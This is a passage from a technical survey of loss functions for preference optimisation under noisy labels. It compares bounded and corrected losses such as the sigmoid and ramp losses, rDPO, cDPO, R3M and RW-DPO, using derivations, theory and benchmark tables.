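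A β that suits one loss may therefore be wrong for another. Tang and colleagues found that β mattered more than the choice among six losses. Showing that the sigmoid loss itself is better would require tuning β and the learning rate separately for each loss, as the ROPO experiments did to some extent. The confound is less of a problem when comparing one method's results at different noise levels. As the share of flipped labels on UltraFeedback rose from 0 to 40%, DPO lost 4.8 points and the sigmoid loss lost 2.6, with the same settings throughout.

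### Preference theory without convexity

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the theory of human choice behind DPO's logistic loss does not require a convex loss. This addresses one reason a developer might hesitate to use the non-convex sigmoid loss, which is that it seems to be an engineering trick without a basis in that theory.

Zhou and colleagues generalize DPO's two parts, the Bradley-Terry model and the log loss. Their choice model requires only that the probability of preferring one response to another rise with the difference in their rewards, and it lets annotators abstain. For any such model and any loss that strictly falls as the margin rises, their main theorem constructs a strictly proper loss that connects the two.

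The construction is short. Let q be the modelled probability that response A wins, and let ℓ₀(q) be the loss when B wins, which follows from the chosen margin loss. The loss ℓ₁(q) when A wins must then satisfy

ℓ₁′(q) = −((1 − q)/q) · ℓ₀′(q),

because this makes the expected loss lowest at the true probability. With the Bradley-Terry model, the Savage loss has ℓ₀ = q², and solving the equation gives ℓ₁ = (1 − q)². The sigmoid loss has ℓ₀ = q, which gives ℓ₁ = q − log q − 1.

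Training applies the same margin loss whichever response wins, so the sigmoid loss is 1 − q when A wins, and training never uses the constructed ℓ₁. With the Savage loss, training does use the constructed ℓ₁. So although the theorem shows that a proper loss containing the sigmoid loss exists, training with the sigmoid loss doesn't recover the strength of a preference. The theorem doesn't cover the ramp loss, which has flat parts, or IPO's squared loss, which rises again at large margins.

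Zhou and colleagues add what they call a toy experiment. Their loss equals the exponential loss e^(−z) for margins above log(2/a) and bends below that point, so that it never exceeds a ceiling a. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for 200 steps on UltraFeedback, without added flips, and compared the result with a model trained on the exponential loss:

| Ceiling a | Loss bends below margin | Win rate against exponential loss |
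|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.41 | 53.0% |
| 6 | −1.10 | 54.5% |
| 10 | −1.61 | 44.6% |

The loss with a ceiling of 10 is the closest to the exponential loss, but its result is the furthest from 50%. Each setting had only two runs, so differences between runs may well be as large as the gains. The experiment shows that a bounded loss can train a language model, but it doesn't test robustness to wrong labels.

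### KTO's value function

KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, reached a bounded loss from behavioural economics. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, drew on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and care less about each further unit. Their method doesn't need pairs. Each response has a label of desirable or undesirable, and its loss is

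1 − σ(r − b) if desirable, and 1 − σ(b − r) if undesirable,

where r is the implicit reward and b is a baseline that reflects how far the policy has moved from the reference. Developers can weight the two kinds differently. With equal weights and a fixed baseline, this is the sigmoid loss with r − b in place of the difference between two rewards. A response that strongly contradicts its label hardly affects training.

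Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret this in much the same way as later work on redescending losses. KTO may ignore mislabelled responses, but it may also ignore correct ones that are hard to learn. They therefore expect DPO to do better when the data contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better when noise and contradictions are common. They base this on a theoretical analysis, which includes a worst case where DPO favours the minority's choice and KTO favours the majority's.

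The single-response format also lacks the protection of swapping two responses. If users press "like" carelessly but "dislike" only with good reason, the two labels have different flip rates, and swapping can't average them out because each example has only one response. KTO's loss then gives the two labels different effective weights.

### Losses found by automated search

Some researchers have let a program look for better losses. Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to propose losses as code, trained a model with each one, and reported the scores back to GPT-4 for the next proposal. Their best find, DiscoPOP, blends two convex losses:

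ℓ(z) = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−z)) + s · e^(−z), where s = σ(20z).

The resulting loss is non-convex, with a local minimum at a margin of about −0.12 and a local maximum at about 0.07. All comparisons start at a margin of zero, where gradient descent lowers the margin instead of raising it. Training still works, presumably because comparisons share weights and random variation between batches moves many of them past the local maximum.

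This non-convexity does not make DiscoPOP more robust to badly mislabelled comparisons. At large negative margins s is almost zero, so the loss is unbounded and its gradient is almost the same as DPO's. The search that produced DiscoPOP selected losses by how well models conversed after training on an ordinary dataset, so it did not select for robustness to wrong labels.

In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (earlier titled *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*), Alfano, Sapora and colleagues did search for objectives that suit noisy data. To reduce the computation needed, they used simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo instead of language models. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find objectives suited to particular flaws in the data, such as wrong labels or demonstrations of mixed quality. These objectives beat existing methods on the tasks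 they were evolved for.

Alfano and colleagues derive their family of objectives from mirror descent, an optimisation method that allows different measures of distance between policies. Their search therefore changes how a policy's probabilities are converted into rewards, a conversion DPO makes with the log-ratio. Zhou and colleagues warn that such changes can break properness. Alfano and colleagues' success suggests that an objective can be adapted to noisy labels, but it doesn't show that a bounded loss of the margin is the best way to do it.

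## Training difficulties of bounded losses

The flat part of a bounded loss protects a model from wrong labels, but it can also stop the model from learning correct ones. Whether this happens depends mainly on where the margins start and how far training moves them.

### Convexity in the margin and in the weights

If the margin is linear in the weights, the logistic loss gives a convex training objective, and gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest loss. In a neural network, the margin is not linear in the weights, so the objective is non-convex with any of these losses. For example, if the margin is w₁w₂, the product of two weights in sequence, the logistic loss is 0.31 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 0.69 at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function's value at a midpoint is never more than the average of its values at the two endpoints.

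When a developer trains all the weights of a language model, even DPO's loss is not guaranteed to be convex in those weights, so replacing it with the sigmoid loss gives up no such guarantee. The replacement does change which comparisons affect training, because a comparison on a flat part of the loss produces almost no gradient.

### The flat tail

Suppose a label is correct but the model gives it a margin of −5, and no other comparison affects that margin. It then rises at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solve this kind of equation for DPO and IPO. The same calculation for the bounded losses gives the training time needed to bring the margin back to zero, in units where a slope of 1 raises the margin by 1:

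| Starting margin | Logistic | Savage | Sigmoid | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 11 | never |
| −5 | 6.0 | 83 | 158 | never |
| −10 | 11 | 11,029 | 22,046 | never |

When gradient descent adjusts the margin of a single misranked comparison, the time needed to correct the ranking grows with the size of the initial negative margin. It grows about linearly under the logistic loss and exponentially under the Savage and sigmoid losses, which are bounded and have gradients near zero in the tail where margins are very negative. In real training, comparisons share weights, so updates from similar comparisons can move one out of the tail or push it further in.

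### Underfitting in image classification

The best-known case of this problem involves mean absolute error (MAE), which equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. With two classes it is the sigmoid loss. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, showed that it can perform poorly with deep networks on difficult datasets. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, reproduced the failure without any added label noise. Cross-entropy here is the logistic loss extended to many classes, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

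| Loss | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100.0 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| MAE | 98.7 | 91.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. The network is large enough to fit CIFAR-100, because it does so when trained with cross-entropy, but with MAE it hardly learns even the training images.

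The difficulty comes from where training starts. An image's gradient scales with 1 − p under cross-entropy and p(1 − p) under MAE, where p is the probability the network gives the labelled class. An untrained network gives each of 100 classes a probability of about 1%, so these factors start at about 0.99 and 0.0099. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) gives the same explanation. If the margin compares the labelled class with all the others together, the average starting margin under Ou and Zhang's approximation is about −2.6 with ten classes and −5.1 with 100. On CIFAR-100, most correctly labelled images therefore start in the flat tail of the loss, and the learning rate falls to zero before they can leave it.

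Ou and Zhang confirmed this by stretching MAE's weighting function so that the starting margins fell on its responsive part. This raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 from 3.7% to 71.0%. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, accuracy rose from 1.3% to 60.6%, compared with a previously published 39.9% for cross-entropy.

### Compromises between robustness and speed

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalized cross-entropy (GCE), (1 − p^q)/q, as a remedy. It equals MAE at q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy as q falls to zero. Its gradient with respect to the labeled class's logit has magnitude p^q(1 − p). With q = 0.5, an image whose label has probability p = 1% therefore produces a gradient ten times as large as under MAE and a tenth as large as under cross-entropy. ROPO's mixture of logistic and sigmoid losses is a similar compromise.

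Another approach makes a loss symmetric by dividing it by the sum of its values over all possible labels. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) found that this also causes underfitting, because a growing denominator can lower the loss even when the probability of the labelled class stays the same. The proposed fix adds a second robust loss that penalizes probability assigned to the other classes.

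Lemire Paquin and colleagues keep exact symmetry. Their SGCE is the symmetric part of GCE, and their α-MAE mixes MAE with the unhinged loss:

(1 − α) · unhinged + α · C · (1 − p), for C classes.

With two classes, the gradient of α-MAE with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 at a margin of zero for every α. At very negative margins the magnitude approaches (1 − α)/2, so at α = 0.5 a label that the model strongly contradicts still produces about half the gradient it would at a margin of zero. The loss is symmetric but unbounded, and it tolerates random label flips without its gradient vanishing at very negative margins.

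*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* derives each loss by choosing a slope and integrating it. Its two losses, BEF and BQF, use an exponential and a quadratic slope, respectively. Each has one term that raises the labelled class against the rest and another that compares it with every other class separately. In an untrained network, the labelled class starts with a probability near 50% in each of these pairs, however many classes there are, which probably helps avoid the slow start of MAE.

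These are accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent. The first five rows come from Lemire Paquin and colleagues and the last four from the base-function paper:

| Loss | 0% flips | 40% flips | 80% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 |
| MAE | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| GCE | 61.4 | 56.4 | 21.5 |
| SGCE | 74.6 | 63.5 | 31.6 |
| α-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 71.4 | 40.0 | 7.8 |
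| GCE | 64.6 | 57.5 | 20.8 |
| BEF | 71.9 | 64.6 | 32.8 |
| BQF | 71.5 | 64.6 | 29.8 |

Labels with an 80% flip rate are still informative because the wrong labels are spread over 99 classes, so the correct one is still the most common. Cross-entropy results on clean data differ by six points between the two sets of experiments, so only comparisons within each set are safe. In both sets, the 2026 losses match or come close to cross-entropy on clean labels and beat it by 16 to 25 points when 40% of labels are flipped.

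Their lead over GCE is less certain. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also tried keeping the learning rate constant for 95% of training instead of lowering it gradually. With 40% of labels flipped, this change raised GCE from 56.4% to 64.1% and lowered α-MAE from 65.9% to 64.4%. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, BEF scored 70.0%, GCE 69.1% and cross-entropy 68.0%.

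### DPO starts on the steep part

Every margin in DPO starts at zero, where the sigmoid loss is steepest and the ramp loss is in the middle of its slope. No comparison starts in the flat tail, so MAE's failure on CIFAR-100 has no direct counterpart in DPO. Warming up with ordinary DPO before switching to a bounded loss removes this advantage, because the margins have spread out by the time of the switch.

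Training can still push correct comparisons into the tail. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, the longer response is better in 98 and contains a dangerous mistake in the other two. A linear reward with one weight for length and one for avoiding the mistake can fit all of them. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent on the logistic loss soon ranks all 100 correctly. With the sigmoid loss, the same amount of training leaves the two exceptions misranked, at a margin of about −5.4, and training a thousand times longer lowers the margin to about −12.

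Large enough weights on both features rank everything correctly, with almost no sigmoid loss. Gradient descent does not reach these weights because the 98 ordinary comparisons raise the weight on length before the two exceptions have much effect.

Wrong labels also end up in the tail, and in image classification they tend to end up there more often than correct ones. When Ou and Zhang trained on CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, correct labels pulled on average 1.3 times as hard as wrong ones under MAE, but only about half as hard under cross-entropy. The errors lowered accuracy by 10 points under MAE and 29 points under cross-entropy.

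Bounded losses can become less robust to wrong labels as training continues. Once the model has learned the correct labels, they too contribute little to the gradient, and the wrong labels can then dominate it. MAE eventually fitted the wrong labels, as cross-entropy did, when trained for a long time on handwritten digits at a constant learning rate. However, cross-entropy was robust at some learning rates. The training schedule can therefore matter as much as the loss.

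### When the ramp reaches its ceiling

At β = 0.1, the ramp loss becomes flat once the log-ratio difference exceeds 10 in magnitude. The loss there is 0 if the model agrees with the label and 1, its maximum, if the model disagrees.

Consider one comparison under plain gradient descent with learning rate η. Let G be the squared length of the gradient of the log-ratio difference, and treat it as constant. The slope of the ramp with respect to that difference is β/2, so each step changes the difference by ηGβ/2. It has to change by 1/β, which takes

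T = 2/(ηGβ²) steps.

Doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps, while doubling β cuts it to a quarter:

| β | Log-ratio difference at the bend | Steps, relative to β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |

Randomly flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the average slope by 1 − 2ε, so a flip rate of 40% multiplies the number of steps by five. With Adam, the number of steps scales more like 1/β than 1/β².

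In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and plain gradient descent at different values of β. The first gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%. The policy's per-token KL divergence from the reference reached 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at β = 0.0005 the policy barely moved. A smaller β is meant to let the policy move further, but below some point it only slows training.

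Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training effectively stops when the slope falls below a tolerance τ, which gives DPO a final log-ratio difference of

(1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

With the fitted τ of about 0.0006, this value is 51 at β = 0.1, well past the ramp's bend at 10. The estimate is rough because the fit matched only the curve's shape and left its vertical scale free. Under the same assumption, training on the ramp loss either makes no progress, if β is below 2τ, or continues to the bend, because the ramp's slope doesn't shrink before then.

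Larger models' margins also move away from their initial value of zero during training. *LSC-DPO* (2026) trains Llama3-8B on two parts of Anthropic's HH data and reports that DPO's gradient shrinks over training when β is fixed. The proposed method lowers β when the average margin rises above a target and raises β when it falls below. The same method could keep most comparisons on the sloped part of the ramp loss, where the gradient is nonzero.

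When all margins stay on the sloped part of the ramp loss, the loss acts as a rescaled unhinged loss. It keeps the robustness guarantee for symmetric losses, but a wrongly labeled comparison still produces as large a gradient as a correctly labeled one. The ramp loss protects against individual wrong labels only where it reaches its maximum and the gradient is zero. There, the model also stops learning from correct labels that contradict its predictions.

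A model that reaches the bend of the ramp loss is also more confident than a DPO model when the data is very noisy. Xu and colleagues show that, when some labels are flipped, DPO's log-ratio difference settles at (1/β)log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the flip rate. At β = 0.1, this is 22 for a flip rate of 10% and 4 for a rate of 40%. With the ramp loss, the difference moves toward 10 in both cases.

### Guarantees for non-convex gradient descent

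For linear classifiers, there is some theoretical evidence that gradient descent can succeed on a sigmoid loss. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where an attacker chooses which labels to reverse. Its algorithm minimises the sigmoid loss of the margin divided by a width s, while keeping the weight vector at length 1. It reaches an error of at most a constant times opt, the error of the best linear classifier on the corrupted data, plus any small tolerance the user sets.

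The proof shows that every direction with a small gradient is close to the best classifier or to its opposite. The algorithm therefore keeps a list of candidates and tests them on fresh examples. The width s has to suit the noise. If it is too small, only examples near the decision boundary influence training, and all of those could be mislabelled. A very large β carries the same risk, since 1/s plays the role of β.

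The features must be "well-behaved", which means that they have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, and that their density in any two dimensions is bounded, not too low near the centre, and falls off far from it. Gaussian and other log-concave distributions meet these conditions, but a distribution on a few repeated points, as in Long and Servedio's example, does not. Nobody has shown that the features of a language model meet them.

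Convex losses provably do worse on some data of this kind. These are the lower limits on their error, with constants left out:

| Features | Error with any convex loss | Value at opt = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt · √log(1/opt) | 2.1% |
| Log-concave | opt · log(1/opt) | 4.6% |
| Heavy-tailed (s = 3) | opt^(2/3) | 4.6% |

In the last row, s measures how fast the tails fall off, not the width. The attack flips the labels of points far from the centre, which in preference data would be the comparisons with the largest feature differences. Unlike Long and Servedio's datasets, a single noisy distribution defeats every convex loss at once.

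The gap in the table is modest, and the constants in the positive result are very large. With Gaussian features, the main lemma applies only if fewer than one label in a hundred million is wrong. Above that rate, the theorem holds because its constant is so large that the bound allows any error. The theorem shows how the error scales with opt, but it gives little information about a dataset with 10% wrong labels.

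*Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) narrowed the gap by improving the guarantees for convex losses. On well-behaved data, logistic regression can have an error proportional to √opt, where √opt is 10% if opt is 1%. If the density also changes smoothly with direction, the error falls to about opt, up to a logarithmic factor. A second round of training with a hinge-type loss, started from the logistic solution, achieves the same error without that condition. Both steps are convex, and the number of examples they need grows as 1/e² for a tolerance e, compared with 1/e⁴ for the sigmoid method.

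A small quadratic penalty can also remove the flat part of a capped loss. *Robust Learning Meets Quasar-Convex Optimization* (Kabgani, Lara and Ahookhosh, 2026) studies the function min(‖v‖, τ) + μ‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the distance from a target and τ is now the cap. If μτ is below one half, every stationary point is a global minimum, even though the function is not convex. This result covers only a single target. When comparisons have conflicting labels, different solutions minimize their losses, and the sum of the capped losses can have several minima.

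## Modelling the flips: corrected likelihoods and per-comparison weights

Modelling the label flips also produces a bounded loss, without the developer having to choose its shape. DPO's logistic loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to a label. If some labels are flipped, that probability is wrong, and correcting it makes the loss level off at large negative margins.

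### The exact likelihood

If every label flips with probability ε, the probability of an observed label changes by the earlier formula for symmetric flips, and the loss becomes

ℓ(z) = −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

The sum in brackets is never below ε, because even a label that completely contradicts the model could be a flip. So the loss never exceeds −log ε, which is 2.3 at a flip rate of 10% and 4.6 at 1%.

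The pull of a comparison under this loss is w(z) − σ(z), where

w(z) = (1 − ε)σ(z) / [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

is the probability that the label did not flip, given the margin. Both terms vanish as the margin becomes more negative, so the loss is redescending and can't be convex. The pull is strongest at a margin of −½ log((1 − ε)/ε), which is −1.1 at a flip rate of 10% and −2.3 at 1%. The rarer flips are, the more strongly the model must contradict a label before its pull starts to fade.

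### cDPO and rDPO

Write D(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) for DPO's loss. The loss on the reversed label is D(−z) = D(z) + z. Since −log is convex, the exact loss is at most the weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − ε)D(z) + εD(−z) = D(z) + εz.

Eric Mitchell proposed this upper bound in a 2023 note as conservative DPO (cDPO). It amounts to label smoothing, which replaces each hard label with a probability of 1 − ε.

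Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss whose average over the random flips equals DPO's loss on the clean labels. Their solution, robust DPO or rDPO, is

[(1 − ε)D(z) − εD(−z)] / (1 − 2ε) = D(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

So cDPO and rDPO add straight lines with opposite slopes to the same loss. A straight line has no curvature, which is why both remain convex. These are the pulls at a flip rate of 20%, with the probability that each loss assigns to a 70% majority preference after the flips:

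| Loss | Pull at margin −5 | Pull at 0 | Pull at 5 | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 62% |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 57% |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 70% |
| Exact | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 70% |

The flips have already moved the majority's share of the labels towards one half, and cDPO moves it further. cDPO guards against overconfidence but does not undo the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the exact loss is biased too, because its average on noisy labels differs from DPO's on clean ones. But the exact loss still has an unbiased minimiser if the model can set each margin separately, as the last row shows.

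With a restricted model, rDPO has the stronger guarantee, because its average matches the clean loss for every model. On Long and Servedio's four comparisons, with g = 0.01 and 10% flips, the expected losses of the two linear models used earlier are:

| Loss | (100, 0), no errors | (2.32, 18.8), two errors |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.24 | 2.27 |
| cDPO | 19.48 | 2.51 |
| rDPO | 0.94 | 1.97 |
| Exact | 1.69 | 2.30 |

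Both rDPO and the exact loss favour the correct model. cDPO makes DPO's mistake worse, because its extra term penalises large margins.

rDPO pays for this in finite data. Apart from constants, it is DPO's loss plus a multiple of the unhinged loss, so it has no lower bound. At a flip rate of 40%, its pull stays between 2 and 3 at every margin, which makes it almost a straight line. A model that can memorise its training labels can therefore lower the loss forever by growing more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones. The exact loss can't fall below −log(1 − ε), although memorising the labels still gives the lowest training loss.

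### What rDPO guarantees

For a log-linear policy, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error in the weights also limits the lost reward, which is at most that error times a factor that depends on how well the reference policy's responses cover the features. To keep the same guarantee as with clean labels, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, the same increase as with symmetric losses. For neural policies, the bound has an extra term that more data does not shrink.

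In the film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO matched the average reward of DPO trained on clean labels, while cDPO scored 0.83, lower than ordinary DPO. rDPO's correction also raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94 when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning.

They also tested rDPO on Anthropic's HH data without adding flips. The true flip rate was unknown, so they tried four values and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved on the untuned model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%.

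### An unknown flip rate

A wrong guess at the flip rate distorts the fitted preferences. If the true rate is ε and the developer assumes c, both rDPO and the exact loss multiply each preference's distance from one half by (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2c). With a true rate of 10% and an assumed rate of 20%, a 70% majority becomes 77%. At these rates, majorities above 87.5% have no finite best margin.

The labels on one comparison do not determine the flip rate. If 62% of them favour response A, the share before flipping could be 70% with 20% of labels flipped, or 80% with 30% flipped. Any estimate has to rely on how well a model trained on many comparisons predicts each label.

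*RE-PO* (2025) makes such an estimate for each annotator, using the exact likelihood with a separate reliability η, the probability that the annotator's labels are correct. It alternates between two steps. The first calculates w, the probability that each label is correct, from the current policy and the annotator's reliability. The second trains the policy on wD(z) + (1 − w)D(−z) and updates the reliabilities. At the start of the second step, the pull of each comparison is w − σ(z), the same as under the exact likelihood, so the procedure as a whole follows a non-convex loss of the margin even though each round uses a convex one.

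*RE-PO* reports gains of up to 7.0% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with Mistral and Llama 3 models. Its proof that the method recovers the annotators' true reliability assumes a perfectly calibrated model and unlimited data.

### From weights to non-convex losses

Other methods attach a weight to each comparison and let training choose it. Suppose the loss on a comparison is wD(z) + P(w), where w lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty P discourages low weights. For any margin we can work out the best w and substitute it, which leaves a loss that depends only on the margin:

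| Penalty P(w) | Best weight | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|
| c(1 − w) | 1 if D(z) is below c, otherwise 0 | D(z), capped at c |
| w log w − w + 1 | σ(z) | 1 − σ(z), the sigmoid loss |

Because w can always be zero, the resulting loss never exceeds P(0), the penalty for discarding a comparison. If that penalty is finite, the loss is bounded and non-convex. Its gradient is DPO's gradient multiplied by the best weight. A developer who filters comparisons is therefore using a bounded loss, even if the training code contains only the logistic loss.

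The first row describes trimming. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits the reward to the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that the model explains best and ignores the rest. The cap c then follows from the data instead of being set in advance. ROPO's filter works the same way.

Dr. DPO is close to the second row. It chooses weights for the whole dataset that average to one, and a larger setting of β′ penalises uneven weights more. Wu and colleagues derive it from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally trains against the least favourable reweighting of the data, but their formula picks the weights that give the labels the highest likelihood. The least favourable reweighting would emphasise the comparisons whose labels the model contradicts, including the mislabelled ones.

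In their example, the model assigns a log-probability of −0.1 to one label and −1.0 to a flipped label. At β′ = 0.1 the weights are 2.0 and 0.0. At the default β′ = 1 they are 1.42 and 0.58, so the flipped label still has considerable influence.

Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH data. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the implicit reward agrees with the label, and GPT-4 judged the wins against the dataset's preferred responses. All figures are in per cent:

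| Method | Accuracy, 0% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Wins, 0% flips | Wins, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO led on every measure, but its win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, while its accuracy fell by seven. Flips are unlikely to improve a model, so differences of about five points in these win rates may be due to chance.

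### R3M and a penalty that never flattens

A penalty that keeps growing can leave the loss convex. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a shift δ to the margin of each comparison to absorb an annotator's mistake. Their method, R3M, minimises D(z + δ) + λ|δ|, and the best shift is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − z, 0).

Substituting this back gives DPO's loss for margins above log(1/λ − 1) and a straight line with slope −λ below it. The pull is therefore the same as DPO's, but capped at λ. A badly contradicted label pulls no harder than a mildly contradicted one, but its pull never falls toward zero. The loss resembles the Huber loss of robust regression, which also replaces the steep part of a convex loss with a straight line.

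At λ = 0.2, the rule shifts every comparison with a margin below 1.39, including many that the model ranks in the labelled order. At the start of training, when all margins are zero, it shifts every comparison by the same amount.

Bukharin and colleagues report that R3M beat DPO in dialogue and summarisation with Llama-2 7B, with and without added flips. They also prove that the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned from clean labels if corrupted labels are sufficiently rare. But the theorem, as written, sets the penalty so high that every estimated shift is zero. Each unit of shift adds 1 to the objective through the penalty but lowers the logistic loss by less than 1. The theorem therefore describes ordinary logistic regression and gives no evidence that the shifts help.

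### RW-DPO: a flip rate for every comparison

Reliability-weighted DPO, or RW-DPO, combines the exact likelihood with a penalty that flattens. In this method, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, the loss on a comparison is

−log[wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z)] + P(w).

This is the exact likelihood with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each comparison. At w = 1 the model trains on the comparison as in DPO, at w = ½ the comparison has no effect, and at w = 0 the model learns the reversed label. The penalty is zero at w = 1, rises as w falls, and stays constant below a chosen weight. Full reversal therefore adds a finite penalty, so the loss is again bounded at negative margins.

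The algorithm starts from a model trained with DPO, since an untrained model has no basis for doubting any label. It then repeats these steps:

1. Divide every margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread, so that the result does not depend on β or on how long training has run.
2. Set w = 1 for every comparison whose rescaled margin is above −c, where c is a chosen cut.
3. Give each remaining comparison the weight v(1 − m)/(2|m|(1 + v)), where m = tanh(rescaled margin/2) and v is the current slope of the penalty.
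4. Train the policy further with these weights.

In the first round v is e^c − 1. With c = 0.85, the value used for the language model, the formula gives these first-round weights:

| Rescaled margin | Weight | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| −1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| −2 | 0.66 | 34% |
| −5 | 0.58 | 42% |

Later rounds lower the weights slightly more, but at this setting they stay above one half. Although RW-DPO can in principle reverse labels, it only down-weighted them in the language model experiments.

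### The limit on finding flips

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can find flips. The error rate for judging a single label, mentioned earlier, is 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true margin. For n comparisons, the expected number of mistakes is at most about n·e^(−m), where m is the smallest value of |d|. Finding every flip therefore requires true margins above log n, which is about 9 for 10,000 comparisons and 13.8 for a million.

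More data makes this harder, because every new comparison is another chance to make a mistake. If half of 10,000 comparisons have true margins of 3 or less, the best possible rule would misjudge at least 237 of them on average. Several independent labels on the same comparison would provide the missing information.

Luo and colleagues prove their positive result for linear models with clear true preferences. If the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction, RW-DPO finds almost all flips above the detection threshold, even when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. They acknowledge that the settings in their language model experiments violate the theorem's conditions. The theorem also doesn't show that repeating the steps improves the direction.

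### RW-DPO in simulations

Luo and colleagues first compared the methods on simulated data from a linear model, averaging over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The error is the distance between the fitted and true weight vectors, divided by the length of the true vector. The angle between the two vectors, in radians, measures the error in direction alone.

| Method | Error | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 |
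| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 |
| Exact likelihood, one flip rate | 0.385 | 0.374 |
| Shifts, as in R3M | 0.393 | 0.377 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 |
| DPO with correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 |

RW-DPO had the lowest error of the methods trained on flipped labels, but the exact likelihood with a single flip rate came within 0.004 of it and had a slightly smaller angle. Per-comparison weights therefore add almost nothing when flips are purely random. Most of DPO's extra error was in the length of the weight vector, which flips shrink, and correcting for one global flip rate is enough to restore that length.

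Separate weights help more when there are no flips. In that case, RW-DPO's error was 0.178, close to DPO's 0.162, while the error was 0.311 for the exact likelihood and 0.445 for rDPO. The last two methods assume a positive flip rate, so they correct for flips that did not happen.

In another simulation, only clear comparisons could flip. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. The shift method flagged 99% of the flips but also 35% of the correct labels, as expected, because it shifts comparisons with positive margins. Simple trimming did about as well as RW-DPO, flagging 94% of the flips and 0.4% of the correct labels.

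### RW-DPO on a language model

The language model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, with β = 0.01 and two epochs. A separate reward model judged the answers to 2,000 prompts against those of DPO trained on clean labels, so 50% means equally good. The win rates, in per cent, are averages over three training runs:

| Method | 0% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
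|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO also adjusts each comparison separately. Both it and RW-DPO beat clean-label DPO at every flip rate. RW-DPO's 1.1-point lead over PLC-DPO at the 30% flip rate is well within the variation between runs (standard deviations of 2.9 points for RW-DPO and 1.8 for PLC-DPO).

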